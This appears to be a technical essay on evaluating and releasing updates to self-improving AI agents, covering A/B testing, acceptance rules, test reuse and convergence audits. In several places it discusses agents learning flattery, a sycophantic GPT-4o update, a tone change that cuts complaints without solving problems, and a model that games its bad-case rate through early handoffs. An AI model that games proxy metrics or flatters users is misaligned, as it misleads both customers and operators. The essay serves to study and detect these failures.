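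Under these conditions, the loop converges to the best value of the penalised objective. As in Hardt's analysis, the penalty produces convergence by shifting the point where the loop settles, and Wu and colleagues give a limit on how far that point shifts. It still depends on the preference source, so if that source prefers flattery, the loop is guaranteed to learn flattery efficiently.

In experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, the penalty raised Llama-3-8B's win rate against a dataset's preferred answers from 23% to 34%. When the researchers trained only the final layer, the setup closest to the theory, the win rate rose from 5% to as much as 13%. Published reward models supplied the training preferences. A reward model can score every answer and does not change as the agent changes, so the experiments did not include the two features of live feedback that the proof excludes.

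## Deciding whether to release an update

An operator who can't guarantee that an update improves the agent can still test it before releasing it to everyone. The updated agent must pass this *release test* before it replaces the deployed one. Engineers usually run the test in stages and can roll back the update if it still goes wrong.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it misses without ground truth |
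|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Failures on cases whose right answer somebody wrote down | Failures that nobody anticipated |
| Replay or simulation | Crashes, invalid tool calls and changed behaviour on recent requests | How real customers would respond to the new answers |
| Limited live comparison | Large changes in complaints, speed or cost | Failures that customers accept, and small changes of any kind |
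| Monitoring and rollback | Damage large enough to set off an alarm | Damage that sets off no alarm |

The early stages of a release matter most when updates are automatic. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns that noisy feedback can make a self-modifying agent behave worse, and that a bad automatic update affects the whole production fleet. It recommends validating each change offline and then rolling it out gradually.

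### Tests before customers see the update

An operator with no ground truth for live sessions can still write test cases with known answers, such as a refund request that arrives after the deadline. If an update fixes 30 of 500 cases and breaks 20 others, the total score rises by ten, which hides the 20 new failures. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore counts changes from pass to fail separately from changes from fail to pass. Some of these changes happen by chance. If the agent has an 80% chance of solving each case, two runs of the same version would show about 80 changes from pass to fail (500 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the operator has to run each case several times.

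The operator should also set the rules for releasing an update before testing it. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the person responsible for a release fixes the test cases, the main measure, the minimum improvement and the cost limit before running either version. Nobody may remove or relabel a case after seeing the results.

A test suite covers only the problems its developers thought of. In spring 2026, several changes made Anthropic's Claude Code worse. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality and stayed in place for four days. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and it could not reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its staff's use of the product. InfoQ (2026) reports that the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, that staff were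 using different builds from the public, and that one bug appeared only in stale sessions. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt, as well as trial periods and gradual rollouts.

Replaying last week's sessions covers requests that the test suite's writers didn't think of, but every customer message after the first was a reply to the old version. A language model can play the customer after that first message, but it won't behave quite like a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent higher than people did.

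*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulation underestimated the agent on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

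Testing both versions with the same simulator cancels out some of these errors, so simulation is better for comparing versions than for predicting a complaint rate. The errors won't cancel if the update changes how the agent handles angry or confused customers, because the simulator rarely simulates them.

### Live trials and rollback

In a *canary* release, the operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version and watches for problems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand what will stop the trial and who may stop it. If the agent keeps learning during the trial, the paper treats each new version as a new candidate unless a separate method covers continuous learning. A loop as fast as Cursor's can't give each candidate a week-long trial.

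Some agents can't have a canary because their memory and credentials belong to a single running copy. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the source code of a personal agent of this kind. The system tests each rewrite on isolated copies and asks the user to approve it. It also keeps the last working version, because a rewrite that passes the tests can still fail in real use.

Rollback limits how long a bad update stays in use, but it happens only after the update has done some damage. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) measured that damage by deliberately introducing worse versions of a robot's skills. When nothing blocked them, they reduced the reward by an average of 14.5%, and the robot usually recovered after about one more round of training. A pre-release check that rejected any loss above 10% blocked them all, which was almost inevitable because every bad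 version lost at least 16%.

For the invented support agent, restoring the old version wouldn't recover refunds that the new one sent to the wrong accounts. The shop would need a separate procedure for reversing payments. It would also need to know that something was wrong, and refunds that were a few dollars short wouldn't set off an alarm.

### How many sessions an A/B test needs

Customers' reactions also vary from week to week for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a live trial takes place while the data are shifting. An A/B test partly solves this problem, because a week of late parcels affects both versions. But the test needs enough customers to separate the update's effect from chance.

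*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb for the number of sessions each version needs:

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the complaint rate and d is the change to detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d.

Suppose an update lowers the support agent's 7.6% complaint rate by a relative 3.13%, matching the drop in dissatisfied messages that Cursor reported. Then d is 0.076 × 0.0313 = 0.00238, and each version needs about 199,000 sessions. The shop has 10,000 sessions a week, or 5,000 for each version, so the test would take about 40 weeks.

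The next table gives the same calculation for larger changes. As before, each newly solved problem removes 0.28 expected complaints.

| Change in complaint rate | Cause | Change in U | Sessions per version | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% → 7.36% | More problems solved | +0.85 points | 199,000 | 40 weeks |
| 7.6% → 6.84% | More problems solved | +2.7 points | 19,500 | 4 weeks |
| 7.6% → 6.08% | More problems solved | +5.4 points | 4,900 | 1 week |
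| 7.6% → 4.6% | A more confident tone | None | 1,250 | 2 days |

The last row shows the change of tone described in an earlier section. It would pass an A/B test on complaints within two days, while a real improvement of 0.85 points would take most of a year to confirm. Releasing whatever passes a short test will therefore favour changes that affect complaints over changes that solve problems.

Weekly updates of the size Cursor reported therefore can't be judged one by one. A one-week test would give a significant result only about 7% of the time, and about one in nine of those results would favour the worse version. Releasing whichever version drew fewer complaints would pick the better version about two times in three. That may be acceptable for a change of wording, but not for a change to how the agent issues refunds.

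Small losses are just as hard to detect. If ten updates in a row each lowered U by 0.85 points, the chance that none of the ten weekly tests raised an alarm would be about 50%.

### Judging several updates together

The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so several small updates are much easier to judge together than one at a time. If ten updates each lower the complaint rate by a relative 3.13%, it falls from 7.6% to 5.5%. Confirming that difference takes about 2,600 sessions per version, or four days.

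One way to do this is to hold back ten changes and release them together. But customers then wait longer for the good changes, and a bad change can go unnoticed among nine good ones.

Alternatively, the operator can keep releasing weekly updates but leave a small group of customers on a *frozen control version*, an old version of the agent that no longer learns. With 5% of the traffic, the frozen version would handle 500 sessions a week, and the operator could detect the combined effect of the ten updates in about three weeks by comparing it with the current version. The comparison would also reveal a series of small losses that the weekly tests had missed.

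A frozen version needs some maintenance to keep the comparison fair. If the shop extends its returns period, both versions need the new rule, or the frozen one will do worse for reasons unrelated to the loop. The operator should assign each customer to one version, since someone who switches between them will judge each against the other. An operator who rents the underlying model must be able to keep using the model that the frozen version runs on. If the loop works, customers on the frozen version get worse service for as long as the comparison lasts.

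### The Two-Gate rule

An update often fixes some requests and breaks others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for accepting such an update only when its gains outweigh its possible losses. The paper considers agents whose harness changes while the model stays fixed. The operator runs the old and new versions several times on the same sampled tasks and scores every run between 0 and 1.

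The *Two-Gate rule* sets two requirements:

- The gain on tasks that the current agent fails, multiplied by the share of tasks it fails, must be at least τ.
- The average change on tasks that it currently gets right, counting rises and falls alike, must be at most δ.

Since all these figures are estimates, the operator also subtracts their possible errors:

guaranteed gain = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D)

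Z is the estimated failure rate, and ε_L, ε_D and ε_Z are the largest expected errors in the gain, the change and the failure rate. The operator accepts the update only if it meets both requirements and the guaranteed gain is positive.

For the support agent, let τ be 0.05 with an error of 0.01, the failure rate 0.20 with an error of 0.02, and the allowed change 0.02 with an error of 0.01. A τ of 0.05 means that the update must fix the equivalent of 500 of the 2,000 weekly failures. Then

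0.05 − 0.01 − (1 − 0.20 + 0.02)(0.02 + 0.01) = 0.0154

The update raises the average score by at least 1.54 percentage points, unless an estimate is off by more than its stated error. The operator decides in advance how much risk of such an error to accept.

These errors are smaller than the shop could achieve with the paper's own estimators. In Cai and colleagues' formulas, uncertainty about the failure rate increases the other two errors. With ε_Z at 0.02, ε_L must be above 0.02 and ε_D above 0.025. The guaranteed gain would then be below −0.0069, and the rule would reject the update. Reducing ε_L and ε_D to 0.01 would take more than 165,000 labelled sessions if the operator allowed a 1% risk of error in each underlying estimate. That is over 16 weeks of the shop's entire traffic.

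So the rule protects users but rejects many good updates. Cai and colleagues tested a related rule on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. Their agent generated 288 candidate changes (including some failed attempts), and about a third appeared to meet the target when the researchers retested them on separate tasks. Only two had passed validation. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038.

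### The performance ceiling and drift

The rule also stops accepting updates before the agent is perfect. It charges each update for the full change allowed on successful tasks, even if the update did no harm there, and a very good agent has too few failures left to cover that charge. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can accept a further update only while

average score < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε_Σ

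where ε_Σ combines the measurement errors. With the optimistic errors from the first calculation, ε_Σ is 0.008. If a solved session scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, the ceiling is about 97.3%.

With realistic errors it can be far lower. One of the paper's examples uses 2,000 stored sessions, 1,000 failures and 20,000 runs of each version per task. With those numbers, the shop would need 104 million runs to judge a single update. Even then, by the paper's formulas, the rule could accept only an update that seemed to fix more than 95% of the failures. Sharper statistical bounds would reduce the number of runs needed, but a loop that uses this rule may stop even when the agent could still improve.

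A second rule in the paper, *Measured-margin*, avoids the ceiling by subtracting the update's measured losses on successful tasks. If the measured loss is 0.005 and the other values are the same as in the first calculation, the guaranteed gain is 0.04 − 0.82 × (0.005 + 0.01) = 0.0277, compared with 0.0154 under the Two-Gate rule. Small gains still take many runs to verify, however. In the paper's design, the runs per task and the number of tasks both grow with the inverse square of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so halving the gap multiplies the total number of runs by about 16.

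Guaranteed gains add up over successive updates as long as users bring the same mix of tasks. If the mix changes, Cai and colleagues subtract the size of each change, measured by *total variation distance*, which is roughly the share of requests that would have to change to turn the old mix into the new one. For example, ten updates with a guaranteed gain of 0.0154 each add up to 0.154. If 1% of requests change in kind each week, ten weeks of drift subtract 0.10, leaving 0.054.

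The deduction applies every week, whether or not the operator accepts an update. If the shop accepted only two of the ten, the guarantee would be 0.031 − 0.10 = −0.069. The agent might still have improved, but the theorem would show only that its average score had fallen by no more than 6.9 points.

An update can itself cause drift. For example, customers who find the agent good at refunds may start to bring it harder disputes. To guarantee a gain after customers adapt, the operator has to subtract an upper bound on this shift from the guaranteed gain. An update that changed 2% of requests would cancel the whole guaranteed gain of 0.0154. The operator needs the bound before release, so it can't come from data collected afterward.

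### Reusing the same test set

A team that runs the same regression suite every week will eventually approve updates that only appear to work. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes. Choosing the best of several candidates favours one that scored well by chance, and testing every week creates more opportunities for an update to pass by chance. Each update also builds on earlier test results, so the agent gradually adapts to that particular set of cases. Standard statistical corrections handle the first two causes but not the third, because they assume the update was designed without using the test data.

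Their method, REUSE, tells the system that proposes updates only which candidate was accepted, if any. It doesn't reveal scores or individual failures. Later proposals can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of past decisions, and REUSE divides its permitted risk of error among all the sequences that could have occurred. After p acceptances, the risk allowed for each comparison in round t is

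δ = α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

where α is the total risk for the whole run, K is the number of candidates per round, and C(t−1, p) counts the ways in which p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds.

Suppose the old and new versions differ on 200 of a suite's 2,000 cases, and the new one wins 130 of those. Two equally good versions would produce a result at least that favourable to the new one about once in 70,000 tries. With one candidate per round and α at 5%, this is enough evidence in the first round but not in the tenth, after three acceptances. Over that time, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

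Sun and colleagues tested the method by having a language model repeatedly modify a program that classifies forest cover, with up to eight proposed changes in each of 200 rounds. They ran each method 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. These are the results with a test set of 2,000 examples.

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | Share that were false | Final gain (percentage points) |
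|---|---|---|---|
| Best score among the new candidates | 13.0 | 19.2% | 7.04 |
| Search from a pool of top versions | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.72 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 2.1% | 6.45 |
| One 5% risk split evenly over all tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 |

REUSE accepted no false improvements, but its final gain was no better than the gain from taking the best score. The false improvements that the best-score rule accepted therefore did little lasting damage, perhaps because later changes made up for them. They would matter more for an agent that handles refunds, since customers would use each bad version until it was replaced.

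The large advantage over an evenly split risk is also hard to explain from the formula alone, because by round 20, after one acceptance, REUSE requires evidence at least 30 times stronger than the even split does. Part of the difference may come from something other than the error budget, such as how each method chose its candidates. With 10,000 test examples, the gap was smaller, at 7.19 against 6.90.

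To use REUSE, the shop would have to keep two sets of cases. An editor model could read and learn from the failures in one set but would receive only accept-or-reject decisions from the other. The guarantee also assumes that the tasks don't drift, so the shop would have to replace old cases as its customers' requests changed.

### A simpler acceptance rule

Many systems use much looser rules. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a model proposes edits to its own harness after studying its failures on one set of tasks, while a second set stays hidden from it. The system accepts an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and doesn't fall on the other.

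The rule doesn't account for chance. Each version attempts each task twice, and a single extra pass is enough for an edit to be accepted. If an edit does nothing, its score is about as likely to rise as to fall on each set, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of being accepted, or slightly more because ties are allowed. The rule also compares only totals, so it would accept an edit that fixed five tasks and broke four. The model never sees the hidden tasks, but the system uses them in every round to choose which edits to keep, so they no longer provide an independent measure of the final result.

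Self-Harness nevertheless improved three models on three benchmarks, on both sets of tasks in every case. Some gains are far too large to be luck, such as GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps. Others are tiny, like GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the hidden tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, which amounts to one extra pass in 66 attempts.

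Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger test. A loose rule can work well when most edits are useful and the benchmark measures whether a task succeeded, but the support agent's operator can't rely on either condition.

### What the guarantees cover

All these rules compare versions by a measured score. If that score is a proxy, even a perfect test shows only that the proxy has risen. This is why OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good in its A/B test.

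The relation between the two gains is simple arithmetic:

gain in U = gain in R − growth in the gap between R and U

The support agent's change of tone raised R by 3.0 points but did not change U, so the gap between them widened by 3.0 points. More sessions would let the operator estimate the gain in R more precisely, but would give no information about the gap.

Cai and colleagues address this limit. If the measured reward never differs from users' true benefit by more than ε on any outcome, the guaranteed gain in benefit is the guaranteed gain in reward minus 2ε. With a gain of 0.0154, ε would have to be below 0.0077 for any benefit to be guaranteed. But when both the reward and the true result are either 0 or 1, a single wrongly scored outcome makes ε equal to 1, and the guarantee becomes useless. An unreported failure has this effect, because the shop scores it 1 when it should score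 0.

The proof also works with a milder condition, in which the operator subtracts the shares of sessions that the reward scores wrongly for the old and new versions. In the invented shop, the old version has 1,400 failures without a complaint and 160 complaints about successful sessions, so the reward is wrong in 15.6% of sessions. That share alone is ten times the guaranteed gain. Checking refunds against payment records would reduce the errors for refunds. For other requests, the operator would need people to review sessions from both versions, because the reward may make different mistakes with the new version.

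## Deciding whether the loop has converged

After months of running, an improvement loop usually makes smaller or rarer changes than it did at the start, and its operator has to decide whether it has converged. In 2026, engineers at Salesforce and Meituan each published an account of a production loop. The Salesforce loop often made no change, which its engineers called convergence. The Meituan loop's failure rate was still falling when the published figures ended. Both loops learned from expert or blinded reviews of the work, so they had better feedback than a loop that has only customers' reactions.

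### Salesforce: a loop that stopped making changes

At Salesforce, a language model writes *skills*, which are folders of instructions that tell an AI agent how to do one kind of task. Contributors submit each skill as a pull request, which colleagues review. Sechdeva explains in *Closing the Loop* that reviewers kept making the same comments. The team therefore built a generator with the house rules written into its instructions, then added a weekly loop that updates those instructions from new comments.

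A run goes ahead only if contributors have merged at least 15 skill pull requests and no earlier update from the loop is still open. A language model groups similar comments and ranks them by frequency and severity. An editing agent then makes up to five improvements, changing no more than 100 lines. The edited generator has to pass three checks:

- A skill it generates must activate on the right test queries while more than 80 other skills compete with it.
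- The skill's files must follow 21 formatting rules.
- An LLM judge must find no decline in the quality of the instructions.

Any regression ends the run. If there is none, a person reviews the update.

Sechdeva reports that after six cycles the system "ran out of things to fix", but the cycle counts only partly support this. Two cycles made changes and four made none. The two appear to be cycles 1 and 6, the only ones for which the post describes changes. Cycle 1 filled three structural gaps in the main instructions, and cycle 6 made less serious refinements to reference files. If those were the two, the loop made no changes in cycles 2 through 5 and then started again in cycle 6, which doesn't match the post's account of changes that shrank until runs began to abort.

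Three of the four idle cycles aborted at the entry check. The check counts pull requests rather than faults, so it could stop a run even if the fourteen skills were badly flawed. An unreviewed update from an earlier cycle would also stop a run, although Sechdeva attributes the aborts to a lack of new signal. The post doesn't explain the fourth idle cycle.

Before cycle 7, Salesforce changed its conventions for the metadata at the top of each skill file, and the generator kept using the old fields. Sechdeva writes that nobody except the system had noticed the drift, but reviewers had flagged it in five pull requests. The loop scanned 34 pull requests, found ten patterns and applied five improvements, the most it can make in one run. The episode shows that the loop could still respond to a clear, repeated complaint.

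It is less clear whether fewer comments meant fewer defects. Sechdeva considers a lesson learned when a comment appears in five pull requests in one period and none in the next, but publishes no comment counts. Reviewers may also comment less on faults that are still there, just as the support agent's customers may stop complaining. At Salesforce, a bot reviews every skill, and the loop discards bot replies as noise. If the bot flags a fault first, a human reviewer has little reason to repeat it, so the loop may never receive feedback that the generator still makes the mistake.

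Salesforce could check this by asking experienced reviewers to list every fault in a random sample of new skills before anyone else has commented. Without such a check, the evidence supports update convergence for a few cycles under one set of conventions, but it does not establish that the generator had stopped making mistakes.

### Meituan: a loop that was still improving

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The agent handles missing items, late deliveries and refunds in seven regions. It originally ran on GPT-5.4, which the team wanted to replace with a smaller model of its own. The team trained the first version, V0, on records of the existing service, then improved it in five iterations.

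In each iteration, the current version serves part of the traffic, and an outside frontier model continuously inspects its conversations. One step picks out suspicious conversations, another analyses them, and an independent reviewer challenges the analysis. Only confirmed failures can be used for training. The judges see the dialogue, tool results and order records, but not which model was responsible or how anyone had rated the conversation, a restriction Jiang and colleagues call *evidence blinding*.

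The outside model then works out whether the agent, its instructions or a tool caused each failure. If the agent caused it, the outside model writes a correction for the first wrong decision, and an independent verifier checks the correction. The agent then learns through self-distillation, as in the experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but from the diagnosis and verified correction instead of the customer's reply. People repair the faulty tools and instructions, and a person approves each release.

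The training labels were therefore not user reactions. Jiang and colleagues considered using satisfaction ratings as a reward but rejected them, because most customers never leave one and the ratings also depend on couriers, refund policy and the food. A low rating can give more reason to suspect that a conversation failed, but it can't establish that it did. The results are evidence for learning from carefully reviewed failures, but they provide little evidence about learning from implicit feedback.

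| Version | Dates in service (2026) | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 | Bad cases | Simulated cases passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Throughout | – | 4.60% | 96.80% | 96.10 |
| V0 | 30 July – 11 August | −4.57 points | 6.42% | 93.00% | 93.29 |
| V1 | 11–18 August | −8.02 | 4.35% | 93.12% | 94.39 |
| V2 | 18–27 August | −4.87 | 4.72% | 94.58% | 94.93 |
| V3 | 27 August – 4 September | −3.13 | 4.47% | 95.30% | 95.42 |
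| V4 | 10–24 September | +0.34 | 4.11% | 95.17% | 95.53 |
| V5 | 5–15 October | +1.73 | 1.97% | 94.10% | 96.07 |

The offline figures come from a fixed test of 559 simulated cases. A simulated case passes if the agent takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and brings about the right result in a simulated order system. A bad case is a conversation from that test in which blinded inspection confirmed a failure. The combined score is

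S = ½ × [pass rate + (100 − bad-case rate)]

A new version replaces the old one only if its S is at least as high, an online comparison with GPT-5.4 supports the change, and a person approves it. The paper gives no numerical threshold for the online comparison, and V1, V2 and V3 all served customers while trailing GPT-5.4 by 3 to 8 points. The first condition prevents S from falling between promoted versions, so its steady rise is not separate evidence that the loop works.

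### Had Meituan's curve flattened?

At V4, the loop had reached a plateau that an operator could reasonably have mistaken for convergence. The combined score had risen by 1.10, 0.54, 0.49 and then 0.11 points, and the bad-case rate had stayed between 4.1% and 4.7% for four versions. V5 then cut the bad-case rate by more than half, the largest drop of any iteration.

The size of the last drop, from 23 bad cases to 11, is uncertain. If the two test runs were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The team also trained four variants with different loss functions and deployed the one with the best score on the same 559 cases, which favours a lucky result. But the four variants had 10, 11, 14 and 16 bad cases, all well below V4's 23, so choosing the best cannot explain the whole improvement. Jiang and colleagues caution that reviewers judged these variants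 in separate batches and did not finalise them uniformly.

A bad-case rate can also be low because the agent attempts less. When the team trained V4 on the same corrections with direct preference optimisation, the bad-case rate was 1.88% because the model handed customers to a human in the first turn. It passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, so the problem was visible in its combined score, S, of 56.61. A small increase in handoffs would be harder to spot, since S can improve while the pass rate falls if the bad-case rate falls further. V5's pass rate was 1.07 points lower than V4's, so handoff rates for both versions would help to interpret V5's improvement.

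Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it with V5. The final difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.47, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +6 points), so V5 may have been slightly worse than GPT-5.4 or clearly better. In the first iteration, bad cases in the offline results fell by a third, but the satisfaction gap to GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points.

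### What each criterion supports

Operators can use several tests to decide whether a loop has converged, and these support quite different claims.

| Observation | What the operator may claim | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| No more updates | Update convergence | Too little feedback, or a blocked approval process |
| Flat proxy | Proxy convergence | A temporary plateau, or a test too small to detect gains |
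| An LLM judge seldom prefers the new version | The judge finds little further improvement | Noise, or errors the judge can't detect |
| No gain above a stated margin, at stated power | Any remaining gain in the measured score is probably below the margin | The score may be a poor proxy |
| Stable audited failure rate | U has not changed by more than the audit can detect | The rate may be stable and bad |
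| Same end state from different starts | The result probably does not depend on the starting version | Every run may have the same bias |
| Recovery after a planted defect | The loop can still correct that kind of defect | Other kinds may draw no feedback |
| Real feedback does better than shuffled feedback | The feedback contributed to the gain | It may have improved the wrong thing |

Only the audited failure rate measures the target directly, but it isn't enough to establish target convergence, which also requires an estimate of the best achievable value, U*.

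### Why a plateau can be uninformative

Gains can shrink, making the loop appear to converge, even when the agent is as capable of improvement as before. If it solves 30% of the remaining tasks in every round, it solves 30% of the original tasks in the first round, 21% in the second and 14.7% in the third.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* encountered this problem in an experiment that gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues. Between successive rounds, the average best score rose by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 for the stronger Claude Sonnet. The averages included solved tasks, which could add only zeros, and the unsolved tasks were increasingly the hard ones. The program also stopped working on a task once it passed, so the later rounds needed for a fair curve never took place.

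The same experiment varied what the agent received from its previous attempt: nothing, its old patch, or the old patch with a list of failing tests. The researchers detected no effect of this feedback (p = 0.61) and no sign that its effect depended on the model (p = 0.45). But the two statistical tests had only 11% and 17% power, respectively. A test with 11% power misses a real effect of the expected size about nine times in ten, so these results are very weak evidence that feedback makes no difference. Reaching 80% power would have taken seven to nine times as many tasks.

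Those power figures apply to the comparison of feedback types, not to the shrinking gains, but the same caution applies when an operator sees no difference between this month's agent and last month's. That result means little unless the operator also states how large a difference the test could have detected.

A comparison with human programmers weakens the case further. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, each commit usually changed less code than the one before, and later commits were typically about half the size of earlier ones. Commits showed a similar decline in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools. Edits may simply get smaller as work nears completion, whatever the quality of the result.

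### Stopping when a judge loses its preference

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu et al., 2026) builds a stopping rule into the loop. In each round, an agent produces a complete code project for each of 30 invented machine-learning research tasks. An LLM judge compares each project with the previous round's version, and another model uses the record of verdicts to rewrite the agent's instructions. The loop stops when the judge prefers the new project on too few of the tasks.

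With 30 tasks, such a rule is imprecise. If the two versions are equally good and the judge allows no ties, it will prefer the new one about half the time. With a threshold of 50%, a loop that had stopped improving would have a 43% chance of stopping in each round. A loop that was still improving, with a 60% chance of winning each comparison, would have about a 10% chance of stopping too early in each round. Lowering the threshold to 40% makes early stops rarer, but a loop that had stopped improving would then run for about ten more rounds on average.

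Comparing each version only with its predecessor can also hide a cycle, in which the judge prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Lee and colleagues argue that successive wins add up to progress, but they assume that a single underlying quality score determines the odds of winning, which rules out cycles. An operator could test this assumption by also comparing the newest version with an early one.

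In these experiments, the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly stopped changing by the fourth iteration. The similarity between successive versions, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.82 to 0.99. Performance levelled off after two to four iterations. After two, the agent beat the same model at its maximum reasoning setting on 20 of the 30 tasks, but it still did not consistently match the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Sonnet may have reached its limit, or the process that rewrote its instructions may have stopped producing useful changes, and the judge's preferences aren't enough to determine which. The experiments had no live users, and LLM judges applied the same criteria when guiding the loop and when scoring its results.

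### Measuring the failure rate with an audit

An audit avoids relying on customers' reactions, but it needs more sessions than an operator might expect. Suppose reviewers examine 300 random sessions from the invented support agent and find that 60 failed. The failure rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 300) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15.5% to 24.5%. Monthly audits of this size that found 19%, 21% and 20% would look stable even if the agent had become a few points better or worse.

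To claim that the loop has stopped producing useful gains, the operator first has to choose a margin, which is the smallest gain worth having. Suppose it is 2 percentage points. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives the number of sessions that reviewers must examine for each version:

16 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.02² = 6,400

Comparing two versions therefore requires reviewing 12,800 sessions. At five minutes each, that takes about 1,070 hours, or 27 weeks for one full-time reviewer. A margin of 5 points would reduce the total to about 2,000 sessions. The operator could also pool weekly 300-session audits and compare one ten-week period with the next. This would detect a change of about 2.9 points, but each period would mix ten versions of the agent.

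After the audit, a team can claim that gains have stopped only if the difference is non-significant and the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain lies below the margin. If the estimated gain is 1 point with an interval from −1 to +3, the update may still have added more than 2 points.

The sessions must be a random sample. Meituan's inspectors concentrated on suspicious conversations, which is a good way to find failures for training but misses some failures in conversations that didn't look suspicious. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe their bad-case rate as a lower bound. If the screening became worse at finding failures, the rate would fall even if the agent hadn't improved.

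*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) adds that the grader must not share the blind spots of the judge that guided the loop. It cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed the same. The shop's reviewers would similarly need payment records to catch the short refunds.

A loop can settle with a persistent error, so even a precise and stable failure rate may not be the lowest achievable. To check, the operator could have experts redo a sample of sessions with the same tools and permissions as the agent. If the experts solved 90% of the problems and the agent solved 80%, better service would be possible, though perhaps not with the available model. Meituan had a similar reference point in GPT-5.4, which passed 2.7 percentage points more of the simulated cases than V5.

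### Running the loop again

A loop may also reach a good or bad result by luck. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that earlier improvements help to produce later ones. In 60% of the studies, researchers evaluated the system on tasks that hadn't been used to select it, but they audited two or more reruns of the whole loop in only 22%. Human coding of a random sample gave lower figures, 45% and 14%. Testing one finished agent several times is no substitute for rerunning the loop, because it measures the noise in the test and not whether the loop would produce a similar agent again.

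The shop could randomly split its customers into two groups and run a separate loop for each. One loop might start with no reassuring sentences per answer and the other with four. Under the rule in the earlier example, where each update sets the number to 1 + 0.5θ, the second loop would go from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Both would settle at two sentences. This would show that the end state did not depend on the start, but customers in both groups would still get twice as much reassurance as they needed.

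The operator should compare the agents' audited failures rather than the wording of their prompts, since two different prompts can produce the same behaviour. Even if a few reruns agree, considerable doubt remains. If the loop ended in a worse state one time in three, three independent runs would all agree a third of the time. Each rerun also learns more slowly, because its group has fewer customers than the original loop.

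### Planted defects and shuffled feedback

A loop that makes no changes may have nothing left to fix, or it may have stopped receiving useful feedback. The operator can tell which by planting a known defect and checking whether the loop removes it. Salesforce's loop passed an accidental test of this kind when the company changed its conventions.

Suppose the shop plants a defect that makes the agent fail in 200 sessions a week that it used to handle correctly. If 40% of those customers complain, the weekly total rises by about 76 complaints, nearly three times its normal chance variation of 27, so the loop should have a good chance of finding the problem. If the defect instead makes refunds a few dollars short and nobody notices, the total doesn't rise. Recovery from the first defect would not be evidence that the loop can correct the second, so the operator should plant both kinds. Defects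 that could harm customers belong in a test copy with simulated users.

The audit needs a similar check. Before scoring its coding agents, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* ran its scoring program on patches known to be correct. The program failed 23 of 50 tasks because of its own bugs, and those failures would otherwise have counted against the agents. The shop could likewise slip sessions with known outcomes into each audit to see how often reviewers judge them correctly.

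To test whether the feedback contributed anything, the operator can run a *null loop*, a copy of the loop in which reactions are shuffled among sessions of the same type, so a complaint about one refund may be attached to another. The amount of feedback, the editor and the release test stay the same, but the reactions no longer indicate which answers were bad. If the real loop raises the audited success rate from 80% to 86% and the null loop raises it to 84%, only 2 of the 6 points came from the link between answers and reactions. The other 4 might come from the editor's general knowledge or from repeated training on the task.

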